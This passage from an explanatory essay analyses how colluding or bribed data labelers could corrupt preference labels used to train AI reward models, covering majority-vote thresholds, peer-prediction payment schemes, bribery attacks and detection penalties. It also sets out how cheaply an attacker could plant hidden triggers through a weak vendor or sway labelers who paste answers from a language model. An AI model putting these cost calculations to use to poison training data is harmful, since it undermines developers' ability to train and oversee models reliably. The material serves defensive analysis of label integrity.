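Suppose three randomly chosen labelers judge each item, and a share f of all labelers collude. The colluders control an item if at least two of its three labelers belong to their group, which happens with probability

f³ + 3f²(1 − f) = 3f² − 2f³.

If the colluders can pick their own items, they can put exactly two people on each target and waste no labels. They then control a fraction 1.5f of the items.

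| Colluding share | Three random labelers | Five random labelers | Three labelers, colluders choose items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 45% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 60% |

With one label per item, an attacker who wants to control 5% of the items must corrupt 5% of the labels. With three random labelers per item, the attacker needs about 13.5% of the workforce, which supplies eight times as many labels, so tripling the labeling bill makes the attack eight times as expensive. But if the colluders can choose which items they label, the attacker needs only twice as many labels as with one label per item, and the developer's costs rise faster than the attacker's.

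These figures rest on the assumption that honest labelers always agree. In the *AlpacaFarm* data, human annotators agreed only 66% of the time, so two honest labelers would disagree on about a third of items and leave the decision to a lone colluder. If 10% of labelers collude, these disagreements raise the share of items decided by colluders from 2.8% to about 11%, although an honest third labeler would have chosen the attacker's answer on some of those items anyway.

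### The √n threshold

A leaderboard or an election adds up all the votes, so the attacker needs to change one total instead of many small majorities. If 10,000 honest voters choose between two equally good candidates, the winner typically leads by about √10,000, or 100 votes. A coalition that adds 10 votes for one candidate raises that candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Adding 100 votes raises it to 84%, and 200 raises it to 98%.

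Voting theorists have shown that the same threshold applies much more widely. Procaccia and Rosenschein argued in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* that the number of manipulators is usually enough to tell whether they can succeed. Under rules that award points by rank, such as the Borda count, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never changes the winner as the number of voters n grows, while a much larger one can almost always elect anyone it likes. Xia and Conitzer extended the result to nearly every common voting rule in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*.

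Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, examined coalitions close to the threshold and proved that their chance of success rises smoothly with their size. They made four assumptions:

- The number of candidates stays fixed as the number of voters grows.
- The rule treats all voters equally.
- Voters choose independently from the same distribution, in which every possible ranking has some minimum probability.
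- Every candidate keeps at least some minimum chance of winning, however many people vote.

The last assumption excludes a candidate whom voters clearly prefer. Overturning such a candidate's win, like overturning a real lead on a leaderboard, takes a fixed share of the votes, which can be far more than √n. The threshold therefore describes close contests, where attacks need the fewest votes.

The theory also doesn't give a usable number of votes. With three candidates, n voters and every ranking equally likely, the formula by Mossel and colleagues guarantees a 95% chance of electing any candidate only when the coalition has about 464√n members, or 464,000 in an election with a million voters. Experiments suggest far fewer are enough. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), which tested a rule that eliminates the weakest candidates one by one, a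 coalition of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

Xia (2022) proved in *The Impact of a Coalition* that, for many common voting rules, the chance that some coalition of B among n voters can change the result is proportional to B/√n, up to a constant factor. Each extra manipulator therefore adds about the same amount to the chance of success, until B is close to √n. Making the last-placed candidate win is harder. Under most rules that award points by rank, the chance that a coalition can do this is proportional to (B/√n) raised to the power m − 1, where m is the number of candidates. With four candidates, halving the coalition cuts the chance to an eighth.

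### Agreeing on an answer that means nothing

Peer prediction pays labelers according to what other labelers report, so they can earn more by colluding than by reporting honestly. Suppose a developer pays two labelers $1 each whenever their labels match. If they read carefully and agree 66% of the time, each earns an average of $0.66 per item. If both always choose the first answer, each earns $1 per item without reading anything. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

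*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on an earlier fix that compares labels across several items. Each labeler earns a point for matching a peer on the same item and loses a point if their label on one item matches the peer's label on a different item. Labelers who always choose the first answer match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Careful labelers match 66% of the time on the same item and about 50% of the time on different items, so they earn 0.16 points on average.

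The repair worked for yes-or-no labels, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to labels with more than two values. Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism counts two labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. They proved that no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and that ignoring the items always pays less. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck reached similar guarantees by scoring labelers on how much information their reports carry about other people's. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes a later mechanism that also pays honest labelers more than uninformative ones, provided each labeler has at least one informative peer, which an honest labeler lacks if everyone else is colluding.

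Chen and colleagues' payment scheme for pairwise comparisons has a narrower guarantee. It compares honesty only with patterns in which every labeler uses the same strategy, so it doesn't cover a group that colludes while the rest stay honest. Even among those patterns, honesty only ties with everyone reversing every label.

### Coordinating on length

None of these mechanisms can detect which feature of an item the labelers are reporting. Suppose two labelers always choose the longer answer. They match every time on the same item and about half the time on different ones, so the repaired payment gives them 0.5 points, three times what careful readers earn, for almost no work. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to favor length. According to Shnayder and colleagues, labelers have no reason to switch to a shortcut if the intended judgment produces more agreement, beyond chance,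 than any shortcut does. Preference labels probably fail this condition because agreement between annotators is low.

Gao and colleagues proved a limit on payment rules that use only labelers' reports and must work without advance knowledge of how honest labels are distributed. If careful reading takes effort and a shortcut such as counting words doesn't, there is always some setting in which every labeler prefers the shortcut. Such a rule can't distinguish correlated reports based on careful reading from correlated reports based on counting words.

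Their solution is to drop peer prediction. The developer checks a random share p of labels against trusted judgments, pays according to agreement with those, and pays a flat rate for the rest. Careful work is worthwhile when

p × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for the shortcut) > cost of the effort.

Suppose careful reading costs a labeler $1 of effort, and each match with a trusted judgment earns $40. If careful labelers match 75% of the time and the length rule matches 50%, careful reading earns an average of $10 more per checked label, so the developer must check just over 10% of labels to make it worthwhile. Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer prediction to the checks never lowers the share needed, under conditions that every such peer-prediction mechanism they knew of meets. A labeler who breaks with a coordinating group loses the pay for agreeing with it,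 so the developer must also make up that loss.

The same checks set a minimum bribe per label that doesn't depend on how many labelers collude. A labeler who reports the opposite of what they believe matches the trusted judgment 25% of the time instead of 75%, and loses an expected $2 per label when 10% of labels are checked. But the rewards in this example average $3 per label, more than the $2.10 estimated for the label itself. Gao and colleagues leave such payments out of their comparison because the rewards they have in mind are grades and points.

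### How many colluders it takes

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before collusion pays under the original form of peer prediction. In its example, 100 labelers each report "high" or "low", and a scoring formula sets each labeler's pay by how well their report predicts everyone else's. A labeler who sees "high" expects 80% of the others to see it too, and one who sees "low" expects 60% to see "low".

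Honest labelers earn 0.627 points on average. If 40 of them agree beforehand to report "high" every time, each of the 40 earns 0.682. Colluders lose points when scored against honest labelers and gain when scored against each other, so a small group loses overall. A group breaks even at 28 labelers, but it needs 45 if members will join only when they expect to gain whichever signal they see. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the workforce.

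*It Takes Two* (2024) considers colluders who can pay each other. Collusion then only has to raise the group's total income, because the winners can compensate the losers. These side payments don't lower the threshold of 28, because the proof by Han and colleagues limits the group's average pay. However, Han and colleagues assume that members can't share what they see once the work begins. *It Takes Two* notes that mechanisms are harder to design when colluders pool their observations.

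Sun and colleagues call a mechanism (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if no group of up to τ participants can raise its total expected payoff by more than B. Under this definition, τ is 27 and B is zero in the example by Han and colleagues. But the definition counts only the labelers' pay, so the guarantee no longer applies if an outsider offers 27 labelers money for a false result.

Other payment rules have no sharp threshold. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies sensors that report numerical estimates. Colluders who all add the same amount to their reports pay a penalty for differing from the other reporters. The penalty shrinks as the group grows and reaches zero only when every reporter takes part, at which point the reports alone can't reveal the fraud.

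### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that the attacker pays only if the attack fails. It works on systems that pay voters for siding with the majority. Suppose three labelers each earn $2.10 if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise. The right answer is A, but the attacker wants B and promises $2.20 to anyone who votes for B and loses.

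| The other two votes | Pay for voting A | Pay for voting B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | $2.10 | $2.20, from the attacker |
| One each | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| Both B | $0 | $2.10 |

Voting for B never pays less, and it pays more in two of the three cases. If all three labelers vote for B as a result, B wins, the developer pays their wages and the attacker pays nothing. Buterin called this the *P + epsilon attack*, after the normal payment P and the small extra amount the attacker offers.

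The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With three labelers per item, at most one can vote for B and be outvoted, so the most the attacker can owe is $2.20 per item, or $2,200 for 1,000 items. On a blockchain, a program can hold that money and pay it automatically, but a labeler on an ordinary platform would have to trust the attacker to pay. The developer can pay labelers a flat rate with spot checks instead of rewarding agreement with the majority, which removes the incentive that makes the bribe free.

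### Why many small voters can be cheap to bribe

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that spreading votes among many people can make a majority cheaper to bribe, even though the attacker has more people to corrupt. He studied Bitcoin miners, who run the computers that add transactions to its record. A majority of them could rewrite recent transactions, but this might destroy the currency's value and with it their future income. The economist Eric Budish had estimated the cost of bribing them as their entire loss. Newman points out that a small miner's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds, so the bribe has to cover only the loss that the miner's own choice is likely to cause.

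The same reasoning applies to labelers. Suppose a labeling project will pay $360,000 in future wages, but the developer will cancel it if an attack succeeds. A single contractor who did all the work would want at least $360,000 to join the attack. If 100 labelers share the work, each stands to lose $3,600. If each has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, joining the attack costs each of them an expected $36, and the attacker can bribe all 100 for $3,600. With 1,000 labelers, each with a 0.1% chance of casting the deciding vote, the total falls to $360. If everyone is certain that the attack will succeed anyway, the total falls to almost nothing.

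Newman estimated that an attack on Bitcoin would cost about $310 million on average, while Budish's formula gives about $25 billion with the same inputs. Newman's figure assumes that miners with 60% of the computing power would join and that none of them controls more than 5%. The attacker has to offer the largest bribes when the outcome is in doubt, and in the worst case the cost could reach $60 billion. Like the P + epsilon attack, this one is cheap only for someone who can credibly promise much more than they expect to pay.

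Newman's argument depends on a loss that everyone shares. It is much weaker when penalties fall only on those who took part, as when Ethereum confiscates deposits or an employer fires labelers who lied.

### Detection and penalties

A larger conspiracy also has more members who might make a mistake or talk. Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEE^BFT*, put this into a formula. They study cloud companies that jointly protect secret data, where K of them would have to collude to steal it. If each colluder has an independent chance q of detection, the chance that at least one gets caught is

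p = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

They assume that one detection exposes the whole group, which then loses the prize. Each member also pays a penalty F, and otherwise they share the prize equally. Collusion loses money if the prize is less than

K × F × p / (1 − p).

The table applies this to labelers, which Shamis and colleagues don't do, and sets q at 5%. A fired labeler loses $3,600 in future wages, while someone using fake accounts loses only the $3 each account cost.

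| Colluders | Chance of detection | Prize needed, labelers | Prize needed, fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $190 | $0.16 |
| 3 | 14% | $1,800 | $1.50 |
| 10 | 40% | $24,100 | $20 |
| 50 | 92% | $2.2 million | $1,800 |

The required prize grows much faster than the size of the group, which is the best reply to Newman's argument. But this result depends on each account being detected independently. Fifty accounts run by one person probably share the same disguise, so a site may catch all of them or none. The formula also assumes that the site detects the accounts in time to stop the payout, which it may not do when the prize comes from a bet on a leaderboard.

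Shamis and colleagues at Subzero Labs estimate that three colluding cloud companies could be deterred from attacking a system worth up to $1.19 trillion. They assume that the colluders could take only 6% of the system's value and that each company would lose $135 billion if caught, which is far more than any labeler has to lose. They base that penalty on how far share prices fall after a security breach, and they take the 15% chance of detection from research on price-fixing cartels. If the chance were 5%, the $1.19 trillion figure would drop to about $355 billion.

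Splitting the workforce among vendors can undo some of the protection. Nag, Bodani and Kumar (2025) show in *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* that when a blockchain service relies on several separate pools of deposits and can be compromised through any one of them, an attack costs only as much as corrupting the weakest pool. Two of the three work for a company whose design avoids this problem, but the result follows from simple arithmetic. A developer who buys labels from ten vendors faces a similar risk from hidden triggers. If a few hundred bad items are enough to plant a trigger, the attacker needs to corrupt only the least careful vendor.

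### Tolerating a dishonest majority

A developer with some trusted judgments may not need to identify the colluders. In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar studied a crowd in which only a share α of the workers is reliable and the rest can collude however they like. They proved that the developer can still select nearly all the good items, while letting in at most a share ε of bad ones, even if most workers are dishonest. Neither the developer's work nor each worker's has to grow with the size of the dataset.

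If a share β of the items is good and a share α of the workers is reliable, the developer has to judge about 1/(βε²) items and each worker about 1/(βα³ε⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms. With α and β at one half and ε at 10%, that is about 200 items for the developer and 160,000 for each worker. Only the developer's workload is practical, although real attacks may be much easier to withstand than the worst case in the proof.

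### Pasting from the same model

Labelers can produce the effects of collusion without communicating if they all copy their answers from the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2023 in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarization task. If 40% of labelers pasted from one model, its answers would decide 35.2% of items under a three-person majority vote. An attacker who found a text that fools the model could then corrupt those labels without bribing anyone. An attack that costs a few hundred dollars against a model grader would also work on a dataset that the developer believes was labeled by humans.

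Software that detects machine-written prose can't catch workers who copy a model's answer when that answer is a single click. Zhang and colleagues instead adapted the Correlated Agreement mechanism. The developer has a popular model label the items, groups them by the model's answer, and compares workers only within each group. Where the model chose A, workers who copy it also choose A every time. They match each other as often on different items as on the same item, so they earn nothing. Careful workers still earn something, because they agree with each other on some of the items where they disagree with the model.

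The researchers tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five common language models. Even when workers had copied the developer's model, human answers correlated more closely with each other than the copied answers did. This difference is enough to catch workers who paste answers or click at random, even if they do so on only some items. In simulations with mixed crowds, the method was more robust than the alternatives they tried. The method can't reliably catch someone who does the work before deciding when to substitute the model's answer. The researchers suggest that catching such workers may require checking many labels against known answers.

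The method also becomes less sensitive as models improve. If each item has a right answer that careful workers find about 78% of the time, which gives the 66% agreement used earlier, and workers and the model make mistakes independently, a careful worker earns 0.16 points per item without the model's labels. When the developer groups the items by the model's answers, the worker earns 0.10 if the model is right 80% of the time, but only 0.03 if it is right 95% of the time. The developer then needs many more labels to tell careful work from pasting.
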